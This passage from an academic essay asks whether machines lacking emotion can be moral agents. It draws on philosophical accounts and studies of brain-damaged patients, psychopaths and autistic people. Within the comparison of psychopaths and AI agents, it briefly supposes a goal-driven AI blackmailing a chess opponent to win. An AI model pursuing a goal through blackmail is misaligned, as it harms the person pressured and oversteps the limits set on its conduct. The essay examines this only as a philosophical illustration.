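The concept of pain is the weakest part of this construction. Semler distinguishes the concept people apply to their own pain, which includes how it feels, from the one they apply to other people's pain. A being with only the second concept would know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the being to work out its obligations and fulfil them.

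She supports this by pointing out that a zombie would use concepts in the same ways as people do. But using the word "hurts" as people do doesn't prove that a zombie understands pain. When Nina's duplicate burns its hand, it shouts "That hurts!", because Nina would. If it means what Nina means, it is wrong, and it will be wrong whenever it says it is in pain. If it means only that its hand is damaged and that it is trying to protect the hand, what it says is true, but it doesn't have Nina's concept.

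A robot could avoid this mistake if its makers told it that it probably feels nothing. It could then learn to apply the concept to people and animals but not to itself. A robot that knew it was unlike us would therefore be a better example for Semler than an exact duplicate.

The robot is still in a worse position than the blind woman, because it has had no experiences at all. She has never seen red, but she has heard music and tasted lemons, so she knows what an experience is. Véliz's requirement is meant for this case, since she asks only that an agent have some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler admits that most of her examples concern conscious people who lack a particular experience, and that there is no known being with moral understanding but no experience on which to test her view. She replies that Véliz's side has to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why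 having felt some pain would help someone understand morality more broadly.

The first demand has at least a partial answer. Suppose a cook asks the robot whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive. The robot can find out whether lobsters guard their injuries and whether they will give up food to escape an electric shock. A person would look at the same evidence, and she doesn't know what it is like to be a lobster either. But she has felt pain, so she knows what the evidence is supposed to be evidence of. The robot knows only that people call some state pain and care about it very much. Like the lobster, it moves away from things that might damage it, but its makers have told it that this doesn't matter in its own case. It can repeat that the lobster may feel something and that it does not, but it has to take people's word that feeling is what makes the two cases morally different.

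Perhaps a moral agent can take some things on trust. Even people who feel pain soon run out of reasons when asked why it matters that a burn hurts. People also need to know how badly someone is suffering more often than they need to know exactly what the suffering is like. Semler cites a similar argument by the philosopher Lidal Dror about people who have not experienced oppression. A robot could learn how bad different pains are from what people would give up to avoid them.

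This trust would make it harder for the robot to correct its teachers. Suppose everyone it learned from believed that a despised minority hardly felt pain. The robot could notice that these people's bodies and behaviour were like everybody else's, and object that its teachers were inconsistent. But if they all agreed that pain didn't matter, it could not object, whereas a person who has burned herself has some evidence of her own. So Semler's claim that the robot could know its obligations is plausible, as long as it lives among beings who feel. Her claim about understanding is less secure, because the robot's explanation of why cruelty is wrong would always depend on something it had only heard about.

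### Motivation and the true sense of agency

Even if the robot has all four capacities, someone might doubt that anything would move it to act well. People often help because helping feels good, or because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Semler replies that these can't be the only moral motives, because then everyone who did the right thing would be after their own pleasure or relief, a view most philosophers reject. A man who jumps into a river to save a stranger wants the stranger to live. If a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, the robot could have that desire too.

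Véliz follows Hume in thinking that moral motivation needs passions. Semler can accept that something besides belief has to move the robot, but deny that it must be felt. Semler also suggests that a being without experience might have more desires for others' good than for its own, since it gets no enjoyment from satisfying selfish desires. This is doubtful, because a chess program gets no enjoyment from winning, yet pursues nothing else. A robot's desires, if it has any, will depend largely on what its designers program or train it to pursue.

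Another objection is that Semler has described only a good imitation of a moral agent. She answers that critics have to say what is missing. If they count only conscious actions, they will have to exclude many human ones, because drivers often brake or steer without being aware of it. She concedes, though, that she won't persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions. She offers a bolder conclusion, that her robot meets the standard for moral agency, and a more modest one, that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say it doesn't. The modest conclusion is easier to defend, given the problem that pain poses for her argument.

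None of this makes present machines moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current systems have genuine agency, because these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and lack critical self-reflection. They do not rule out that future systems could do better. On these views, engineers might remove the obstacles without giving a machine any feelings.

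### Morality without minds

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a much more permissive account in 2004. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. Suppose a hospital's software sets patients' doses, adjusts its methods as it learns from the results, and gives a patient a fatal dose. On this account, which Floridi and Sanders call "mind-less morality", the software is a moral agent even if it has no beliefs, desires or other mental states.

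Véliz explains that they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of the act, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The software would be accountable for the patient's death but not responsible for it, so they do not claim that it is to blame. The distinction has practical appeal because the hospital can identify the source of the harm and correct it or switch it off without first settling whether it has a mind.

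The main objection is that Floridi and Sanders answer a different question, since nobody doubted that software could kill a patient. Véliz argues that calling someone a moral agent already implies that praise and blame can be appropriate, so we can't identify the moral agents first and settle their responsibility later. If the patient's widow asks who is accountable for his death, she wants someone who can justify what happened or admit that it was wrong, so pointing her to the software wouldn't answer her question.

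Floridi and Sanders's definition may be useful for tracing harm through complicated systems, but it also seems to include a rescue dog that learns from its training and finds people under collapsed buildings. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary and uses stricter criteria. Those who doubt that machines can be moral agents are asking whether machines could act for moral reasons, and meeting a definition that leaves out reasons wouldn't show that they could.

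### Whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases his objection to moral machines on the nature of moral problems. He takes the main idea from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and introduces it with three stories.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to do no more, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a philosopher who has argued throughout his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, although he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give.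 Adam consults the app, does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

Brian needs to know how much it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant recommends. Charles's car is making a strange noise, and he follows the advice of an engineer at a garage that a friend has found reliable.

Sparrow thinks that Brian and Charles behave sensibly and that Adam is foolish. Anyone who is good at arithmetic could do Brian's sum for him. If the answer is wrong, he can tell himself that he was right to rely on it. Adam can't hand over his decision in this way. If he comes to believe that he should have chosen differently, he will feel remorse for what he did to his father, and knowing that the app was highly recommended won't help.

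Sparrow argues that a moral problem belongs to a particular person, whose character and history affect what counts as thinking well about it. He does not mean that ethics is just a matter of opinion, since Adam can't make his choice right merely by approving of it. Adam's thinking might be shallow, sentimental or mean, and on Gaita's view these faults are themselves ways of being wrong. In arithmetic, tiredness might cause a mistake, but the mistake consists only in getting the wrong number.

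The same goes for advice. A woman who once had to make such a decision about her own mother might help Adam see what is at stake, and her words would carry weight partly because of her life. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. He thinks a machine can't have this kind of moral authority and can at best advise us as a book does, because it has no life that could show it understands and no face or voice that could show it is serious.

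This shows that Adam shouldn't let the app decide, but not that the app is incapable of moral judgement. He would have been just as foolish to obey a panel of real ethicists without thinking, even though they can certainly make moral judgements. A person can also have good judgement without authority. A thoughtful nineteen-year-old who has never lost anyone might see exactly what Adam ought to do, and why, without having the standing to tell him.

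Sparrow also makes a stronger claim about a machine's own decisions. He thinks a decision can't be a moral problem for a machine unless we can make sense of the machine feeling remorse about it, or of guilt blighting its life. He adds that we could justifiably attribute remorse only to creatures with bodies and faces about as expressive as ours, because otherwise we could never overcome our doubts about whether a machine's output matched what was going on inside it.

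If Sparrow is right about remorse, machines lack much more than authority. But he has to assume that only a being capable of remorse can face a moral problem, which Semler would reject. Sparrow's point about faces is mainly about evidence. A man who loses all movement in his face after a stroke may still feel deep remorse, and his family have good reason to think so because they know what he was like before. A machine would have no such history, so we might be unable to tell whether it felt remorse, but that wouldn't show that it couldn't feel it.

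### What guilt adds to answering for an act

Suppose a care robot gives a woman another patient's tablets, and she spends a week in hospital. The robot could explain how it confused the bottles, admit that it should have checked the label, arrange compensation and change its routine. Semler imagines a similar case in which a zombie, a being that feels nothing, has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why its ignorance of what harm feels like should stop us from holding it responsible.

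P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is closely connected to feelings such as resentment, which respond to the good or ill will that others show us. If a careless nurse had mixed up the tablets, the woman in hospital might want him to realise what he had done to her and to mind about it. People who mind about the harm they have done usually feel guilt, which is painful as well as useful.

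Engineers might be able to reproduce everything about guilt except the pain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will inevitably make some mistakes, so it would be useful to build ones that can interpret people's blame and respond to it. A kind of machine guilt would then help them correct their errors. This functional guilt might well protect the next patient. Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would only be for show. Locking it in a cell would take nothing from it, because it doesn't value freedom.

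A person can be responsible without feeling guilty. An unrepentant murderer is still responsible for the murder, and his lack of remorse usually makes people blame him more. So if responsibility depends on guilt, it must depend on being able to feel it. One reason to require this ability is that blaming someone involves making a demand of them, and there is no point in making a demand of a being that can't take it in. Semler's robot could take it in, at least in the sense that it would treat the woman's complaint as a reason to act differently. But some people also think that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer for what he did. If blame is partly meant to make him suffer, a robot without feelings could never be a suitable target, however well it reasoned.

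For now, people have to answer for what machines do. Véliz warns that if we blame algorithms, those who design, commission and supervise them will escape blame and become more reckless. Sparrow adds that designers or users who put a machine into situations they can't anticipate are responsible for whatever it does there. In her thesis, Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from fully fledged agents, who are also responsible for their acts. A machine that could do wrong but could not be responsible might wrong a patient and leave her with nobody she could properly blame.

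A fully responsible machine would still differ from a person. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, supposes that developers have built machines that feel nothing, reason reliably about morality and act on that reasoning. If two human doctors are equally good at medicine and at moral reasoning, a hospital has no reason to prefer one of them for a difficult decision. But it may have a reason to prefer a doctor to an equally capable machine of this kind, and that preference need not be a prejudice in favour of our own species.

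Semler rejects this view, although she doesn't claim that people would make better decisions. In her view, a machine without experience has no moral status, so nobody can wrong it as they could a human, and it has at most a functional equivalent of felt emotions. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility. A criminal court might be an example, since a human judge who sends a man to prison for twenty years could herself lose twenty years of her life that way, and a defendant might reasonably want to be sentenced by someone who could be imprisoned too.

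Adam's case fits her view better than the claim that machines can't be moral. He could reasonably ask a machine about Zack's chances, and even about which moral considerations he had overlooked. But even if the machine reasoned better than he did, the decision should still be his, because he is the one who loves Zack and will have to live with having made it.

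## Patients and people with unusual emotions

As Semler conceded, nobody has met a being that understands morality but has no experience at all. But some people have much weaker or narrower emotions than most, either since childhood or because of an injury. If one of them lacks the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement and still judges as other people do, those emotions aren't necessary for moral judgement, at least at the moment of judging.

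Someone who loses her emotions as an adult may already have learned what she needed to make moral judgements, just as a man who goes deaf at fifty can still talk. Most emotional deficits are partial, so whatever emotion remains may be enough. If someone loses both her emotions and her good judgement, it's hard to conclude anything, because the same injury may have damaged something else that judgement requires. Suitable people are also rare, and several famous conclusions in this field come from studies of fewer than fifteen patients or psychopaths.

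### Elliot

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, was a successful businessman until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Nerantzi recounts that the operation left him emotionally numb, prone to foolish risks and unable to make trivial decisions. Damasio writes in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort a client's papers.

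Elliot's intelligence and memory were intact. He did well in a standard interview about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. When Damasio's team described an awkward social situation, he could list many sensible ways of dealing with it and predict their consequences, but he then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio suspected that Elliot's reasoning was so cold-blooded that he couldn't give different options different values. According to Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which Tovar-Bohórquez summarises, experience attaches bodily signals to options, and these signals narrow the choice. For example, the thought of lending money to a cousin who never repays brings a sinking feeling, and most people drop the idea before calculating anything.

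Elliot's case suggests that people can keep their moral knowledge after losing much of their emotion, and that emotion may matter more for acting than for judging. But he had decades of normal emotions to acquire that knowledge in. His difficulty also wasn't specifically moral, since he had as much trouble with filing as with anything else. When his emotions faded, he also lost his means of ranking options. A chess program ranks moves by scoring them, without feeling anything, so Elliot's indecision doesn't show that a machine would need felt emotions to choose.

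### Dilemmas after brain damage

Elliot's interview measured how well he reasoned about dilemmas, but someone could reason well and still reach unusual verdicts. Koenigs, Young and colleagues therefore compared the verdicts themselves in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). Their six patients had damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead important for social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. All six had suffered it as adults, from a burst blood vessel or the removal of a tumour.

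The researchers checked that the patients' emotions were unusual. Pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies make most people sweat slightly, but the patients' skin did not respond normally. A psychologist who didn't know the hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and relatives' reports, and judged all three severely impaired in five of the six patients. For comparison, the researchers tested twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage to other parts of the brain.

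Every participant read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Eighteen scenarios weren't about morality. Eleven involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley, and the other 21 involved personal harm, such as pushing somebody off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

The patients differed from the others only in some of the scenarios involving personal harm. In eight of those scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, the healthy and brain-damaged comparison groups almost unanimously said they would not do it, and the patients refused every time. The other 13 scenarios set harm to one person against the good of several, as when smothering a baby would save a group of people. The patients were more willing than either comparison group to do the harm in all 13, and their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those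 of the healthy group. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of healthy people said they would smother the baby, their odds of saying yes would be 2 to 3, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a probability of about 76% for the patients.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules they still knew, against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. The patients judged normally unless these rules conflicted. In those cases, they had less of the aversion that makes most people hesitate.

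Studies of bodily responses fit this explanation. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, while patients with this kind of damage endorse it without showing the response. By contrast, in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed heightened arousal and were less willing than healthy people to harm one person for the sake of others.

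Emotion therefore probably influences some moral judgements. The eight easy scenarios are a problem for the stronger claim that moral judgements consist of emotion. Healthy volunteers rated them about as emotional as the 13 hard ones, yet the patients rejected every act in them despite their blunted social emotions. A sentimentalist could answer that the patients were repeating rules they had learned when they could still feel guilty, or that they still had enough emotion for the easy cases. Damasio, who took part in the study, told Science News for *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge moral dilemmas by reason alone, by emotion alone or by a mixture of the two.

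The patients did have some emotions. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than healthy people do. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients feel little for other people but control their anger poorly when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that altered emotional responsiveness alone does not easily explain the two results. It also points out that the patients played the game for real money, whereas nobody knows what they would do on an actual bridge.

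Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that the damage also disrupts how people take intentions into account. Most people condemn a man who shoots at his neighbour and misses, but these patients tend to judge mainly by the outcome. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* suggests this may be because they have trouble considering anything beyond what they currently perceive, including other people's intentions. If so, the patients may push the man off the bridge partly because they don't vividly imagine his fall, and their lack of feeling may result from that.

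Another problem is that the participants said whether they *would* do something, not whether it was right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students asked both questions, those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice somebody for the greater good, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. Perhaps the brain-damaged patients would also have called it wrong to smother the baby, and would have done it anyway. We would then learn more from the experiment about how emotion holds people back than about how it helps them judge.

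### Injuries in childhood

A person injured in childhood has had less time to learn morality with working emotions. Such cases are very rare, but Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied patients whose damage to the same region dated from childhood. These patients were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule for personal gain, which patients injured as adults reject as firmly as healthy people do.

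The effects on behaviour also seem to be worse when the injury happens early in life. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage before age 16 can lead to an inability to consider future consequences and to severe antisocial behaviour that repeated attempts fail to correct.

We would expect this pattern if children need emotions to learn morality but adults can partly manage without them, as with the man who went deaf. A boy who isn't upset when other children cry may learn only that hitting them gets him into trouble. But the evidence doesn't isolate emotion, because a child who can't think about the future will also find it hard to learn from punishment or other people's reactions.

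Even if children need emotions to learn to make moral judgements, a machine trained on examples might not.

### What psychopaths know

The University of Iowa notes in *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* that people with these early injuries behave like psychopaths in some ways, but that typical psychopaths don't have the same brain damage. Coeckelbergh compared robots that only follow rules to psychopaths. If psychopaths can't tell right from wrong because they lack emotions, that is some evidence that such robots couldn't either.

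Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern diagnosis of psychopathy, thought that psychopaths had a kind of moral colour-blindness. The most influential test of this idea uses the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Sackris explains in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that even three-year-olds can usually tell the two apart. They think a teacher could permit talking out of turn but not hitting. They also consider hitting more serious, think it is wrong at other times and places too, and say it is wrong because it hurts someone.

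In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopaths in a secure institution. They tended to treat conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking them would be wrong even with permission. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but he still concluded that they couldn't make the distinction properly. He attributed this to a weak response to other people's distress, because he thought a normal response teaches children to hold back from hurting others. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues found support for the emotional part of this theory. Pictures of crying faces produced a smaller skin response in 18 psychopaths than in other men, although snakes and angry faces affected both groups equally.

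Sackris points out that Blair's conclusion about moral judgement depended on the answers of only six men, since the other four passed. They were also prisoners, who might have said that talking in class was very wrong in order to seem especially moral and improve their chances of release.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made 109 prisoners choose whether each act was a moral or a conventional wrong, so that nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything equally. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

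The sorting test has its own weakness, because someone can sort acts correctly by knowing what other people consider immoral, just as an atheist can pick out the sins in a list. The test shows that psychopaths know about the distinction, but not that they accept it. Nerantzi reports that when interviewers asked some psychopaths why it was wrong to hit a child to make her cry, they answered that it wasn't socially acceptable, which is true but isn't why it's wrong.

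In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. They used 21 of the dilemmas that the brain-damaged patients had answered, 14 of them about personal harm. They also gave the men a stressful task, which raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. All three groups were more willing to accept impersonal harm than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

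This conclusion may be right, but 14 psychopaths are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where doing harm would benefit others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to do it than the other groups, and in four of those the gap was at least 20 percentage points. The men also said only what they would do, so the study has the same problem as the experiment with brain-damaged patients.

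Larger studies suggest a small difference. Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, describe the findings as inconsistent, and the correlation between psychopathy and willingness to sacrifice one person for several as small but significant. For example, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths in Chinese Culture?* found a correlation of 0.12. Squaring this shows that about 1.4% of the variation in people's answers is associated with their psychopathy scores.

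Even this small difference probably doesn't mean that psychopaths care more about saving lives. Someone who makes the utilitarian choice to push a man off a bridge to save five people may simply be less bothered about pushing him. The *CNI model* separates these explanations by varying whether an act has good consequences overall and whether it breaks a moral norm. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to norms, and in several studies less sensitive to consequences too.

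A 2020 systematic review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues covered 25 years of research on diagnosed psychopaths and, Sackris reports, found them "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. Sackris also says that every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed. Meta-analyses of brain imaging disagree about whether psychopaths have reduced activity in the amygdala, a region that many researchers had blamed for psychopathy. One from 2022, covering 25 studies, found no reduction, although an earlier one using many of the same studies had found one.

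Sackris argues that the search for a deficit in psychopaths' moral judgement has failed because people use the same general abilities for moral judgement as for other kinds. Psychopaths could therefore hardly lose moral judgement alone. If emotions were necessary for judgement, he adds, psychopaths should also find it hard to decide what to eat or wear.

This goes too far, because someone can reason well in general and still make mistakes about one subject for lack of one kind of information, as a colour-blind person may when judging whether a tomato is ripe. Blair's 1997 study suggests that psychopaths may have a specific deficit like this, since they responded normally to threats but weakly to tears. They could then choose lunch without difficulty and still give too little weight to the person they were hurting. Sackris's argument is stronger against the idea that psychopaths lack a separate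 moral faculty.

The diagnosis adds uncertainty. Researchers usually rely on a checklist of 20 traits, scored out of 40. The usual threshold is 30, though Cima's group used 26. One of the traits is pathological lying, which makes it hard to trust participants' answers. Others, such as a varied criminal record, concern what people have done rather than what they feel. Some critics therefore suspect that people with the diagnosis may have little in common except their bad behaviour.

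If psychopaths do judge almost normally, they may be real examples of the amoralist, who knows what is wrong but isn't moved by it. Or they may only be imitating moral judgements, as Tovar-Bohórquez and others believe. Both views predict correct answers, so tests of what psychopaths say can't easily decide between them, and it is uncertain whether psychopaths make moral judgements with little emotion. But the evidence shows that people with seriously reduced social emotions can usually say what is wrong, and that this ability alone doesn't make them behave well.

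### Autism and concern for reasons

Many autistic people are very conscientious, although they often find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argues that they are counterexamples to the view that psychopaths behave badly because they lack empathy. Kennett thinks that autistic people like these, unlike psychopaths, care about doing what they have reason to do. She connects this with Kant, for whom a good person acts out of respect for the moral law rather than sympathy.

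Imagine an autistic man called Owen, who tells a colleague that her presentation was boring and doesn't notice that she is hurt. When another colleague explains this, he is anxious to know what he did wrong. He accepts that the remark was unkind, apologises, and decides not to criticise people's work in front of others unless they ask him to. A charming psychopath might have noticed her hurt at once and enjoyed it. On Kennett's view, Owen can be a good moral agent without the quick empathy that would have warned another person.

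Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science, has described learning social rules largely by observation and logic. She sorted them into groups, including rules of courtesy and "really bad things" such as murder. This is close to the distinction Blair tested, and in 1996 he found that autistic children could make it too.

The main objection to Kennett's argument is that people who have difficulty reading others can still care about them. Owen didn't notice that his colleague was hurt, but he may have felt terrible once he knew. Experiments support this objection. In 2008, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to adults with Asperger syndrome, which is now diagnosed as autism. These adults were worse than others at identifying what the people in the photographs felt, but reported as much concern for them. Blair found in 1999 that autistic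 children's bodies responded to pictures of distressed people much as other children's did.

Psychopaths tend to have the opposite combination. As Nerantzi explains, they can often represent what someone else feels, which helps them to manipulate people, but they don't share the feeling. The contrast between psychopathy and autism could be evidence that moral concern depends on emotion, since autistic people, who care about others, also respond to their distress.

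The philosopher Victoria McGeer raises a related objection that the concern for reasons may itself be emotional. She suggests that some autistic people have a passion for order, which makes rules and consistency very important to them. Kant's respect for the moral law is a feeling too. Someone who gets very upset when a referee breaks the rules of a game may not be good at empathy, but she still feels emotion.

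Kennett's examples show that people can be good without being quick to read others' feelings, but not that a being with no feelings could have Owen's concern. To show that, we would need an example of someone who neither shared other people's distress nor minded it at all, yet reliably did the right thing because it was right.

### From psychopaths to machines

Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath, wrote from prison that he knew many emotions only "through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Nerantzi quotes him to show why people compare psychopaths with AI agents. A customer service chatbot can recognise anger in a customer's words and give a soothing reply without ever having been angry. It is more like a psychopath than like Owen in that it can read feelings but doesn't share them.

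Nerantzi thinks AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but can choose effective means to their ends. She compares both with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory. An agent whose only goal was to win at chess might blackmail its opponent if this were the best way to win.

Psychopaths and AI agents lack moral emotions for different reasons, since psychopaths are sentient and AI agents, as far as anyone can show, are not. Nerantzi cites evidence that psychopaths tolerate pain better than most people, and that this tolerance is linked to their indifference to other people's pain, but tolerating pain still requires feeling it. AI agents also cannot reconsider their assigned goals as a person can.

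These differences limit what the patients can tell us about machines, though some of the evidence carries over quite well. If people with little guilt or compassion can still tell moral wrongs from breaches of etiquette, a machine's lack of guilt is not by itself a reason to think it can't. But nobody in these studies lacked emotion altogether. The patients got angry, and the psychopaths had lived with pain, fear and desire all their lives. A machine that feels nothing would have to make moral judgements without any of these, and no patient has shown that this is possible.

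Evidence that people with impaired emotions behave badly doesn't necessarily apply to machines. People need emotions to behave well partly because they have strong desires to restrain. A psychopath who robs a pensioner wants her money, and a patient who rejects an unfair offer is angry. Without compassion, such people still have greed and anger, whereas a machine might have nothing like them. A man who loses a leg can no longer run, but snakes move very well without legs. A machine built without emotions might similarly avoid harm in some other way, though engineers would have to provide it and test that it worked.

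Nerantzi focuses on what the comparison means for responsibility. She describes two positions on psychopaths, which she calls the Denial Thesis and the Acceptance Thesis, and pairs each with a similar position on AI agents.

Supporters of the Denial Thesis think that psychopaths are not morally responsible, because understanding moral reasons takes emotion as well as intelligence. They argue that blame is a burden, and that it's unfair to impose it on someone who can't appreciate why he should have acted differently. They would extend the insanity defence, which now mainly protects people with problems such as delusions, to people whose emotional deficits prevent moral motivation. Most writers accept a similar argument for excusing AI agents, such as Véliz's.

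Supporters of the Acceptance Thesis think psychopaths are rational enough to answer for what they do. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a person who can't see why injuring someone is a reason against an action still judges that it isn't one, and others can blame him for that judgement. Few people make the same claim about AI agents. Those who do usually argue that the law could treat AI agents like companies, which some countries hold criminally responsible.

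Nerantzi shows that people who hold psychopaths responsible but not AI agents, or the reverse, need to justify the difference. Courts hold psychopaths responsible. In 2009 the defence in an American death penalty case called the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl, who testified that the psychopathic defendant, Brian Dugan, probably did not make choices informed by emotion in the usual way. Suppose somebody thinks that Dugan was fully responsible anyway, but that an AI agent could never be, because it has no moral emotions. She has to explain why that lack is enough to excuse the machine but not Dugan.

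Nerantzi allows for a consistent way to treat Dugan and the machine differently. Dugan could suffer in prison, and he had chosen his own goals, at least as far as anyone does. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on those facts can hold him responsible and excuse the machine, but she can't give the machine's lack of guilt or compassion as her reason.

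## Experiments that change emotion and measure moral judgement

Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid one problem with studying brain-damaged patients, who have usually lost more than emotion. Researchers can give the same story to two similar groups, alter the emotions of one group, and compare the verdicts. They can also measure people's emotions while they judge, which is easier but makes it harder to tell causes from effects.

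### Brain scans and the footbridge

Like Railton's students, most people would divert the runaway trolley but would not push the large man off the footbridge. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and four colleagues proposed that people treat the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch.

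They tested this by scanning the brains of nine students, and later another nine, while each considered 60 dilemmas. Some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the proposed act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than deflect an existing threat on to someone else. Pushing the man and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat counted as personal, while diverting the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet counted as impersonal. The students pressed a button to say whether each act was appropriate.

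The personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in areas linked with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind. Activity during the impersonal dilemmas was more like activity during the dilemmas that weren't about morality. In the second experiment, students also took longer to approve of personal harm (6.8 seconds on average) than to reject it (5.0 seconds), as if they first had to overcome an urge to say no.

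Greene developed a *dual-process theory* from these results. It holds that fast, automatic emotional responses drive *deontological* verdicts (those that fit rights and duties), such as the refusal to push the man. It also holds that slower, controlled reasoning drives utilitarian verdicts, and that the two processes sometimes compete. This reverses the usual association of Kant's deontological ethics with reason. If the theory is right, emotion influences some moral judgements much more than others.

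### Problems with the dilemmas and the scans

The difference in reaction times turned out to be an artefact. Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the personal dilemmas varied widely. In one, an architect wonders whether to push his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him, a question almost everyone can answer quickly.

Suppose, for example, that ten people consider the architect dilemma and each takes 4 seconds, with nine saying no and one saying yes. The same ten then consider a harder dilemma and each takes 7 seconds, with five on each side. Within each dilemma, yes and no answers took equally long. But if we pool the answers, the average yes took 6.5 seconds and the average no 5.1, because nine of the ten quick answers were refusals to kill the boss.

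McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the original data and found that something like this had happened. In dilemmas with a real conflict between saving lives and not doing harm, people approved as quickly as they refused. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted this but argued that later experiments still supported his theory. In one, published in 2008, about 80 students judged difficult dilemmas while also watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed their utilitarian verdicts but not their deontological ones, though it didn't make utilitarian verdicts any less common.

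The brain scans are also hard to interpret. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), a larger study of 41 people, linked utilitarian verdicts on difficult personal dilemmas with activity in a region associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. But Berker notes that activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the supposed emotion areas from 2001, also predicted utilitarian verdicts. Activity in such an area doesn't prove that someone is feeling emotion, because one part of the brain may have several functions. Greene and his colleagues also added a test to the first experiment in which five people named the colours of printed words. Emotional words produced no significant extra activity in the emotion areas. The researchers inferred that the dilemmas did more than expose people to upsetting words, but the result also makes it less clear that these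 areas respond to emotion as such.

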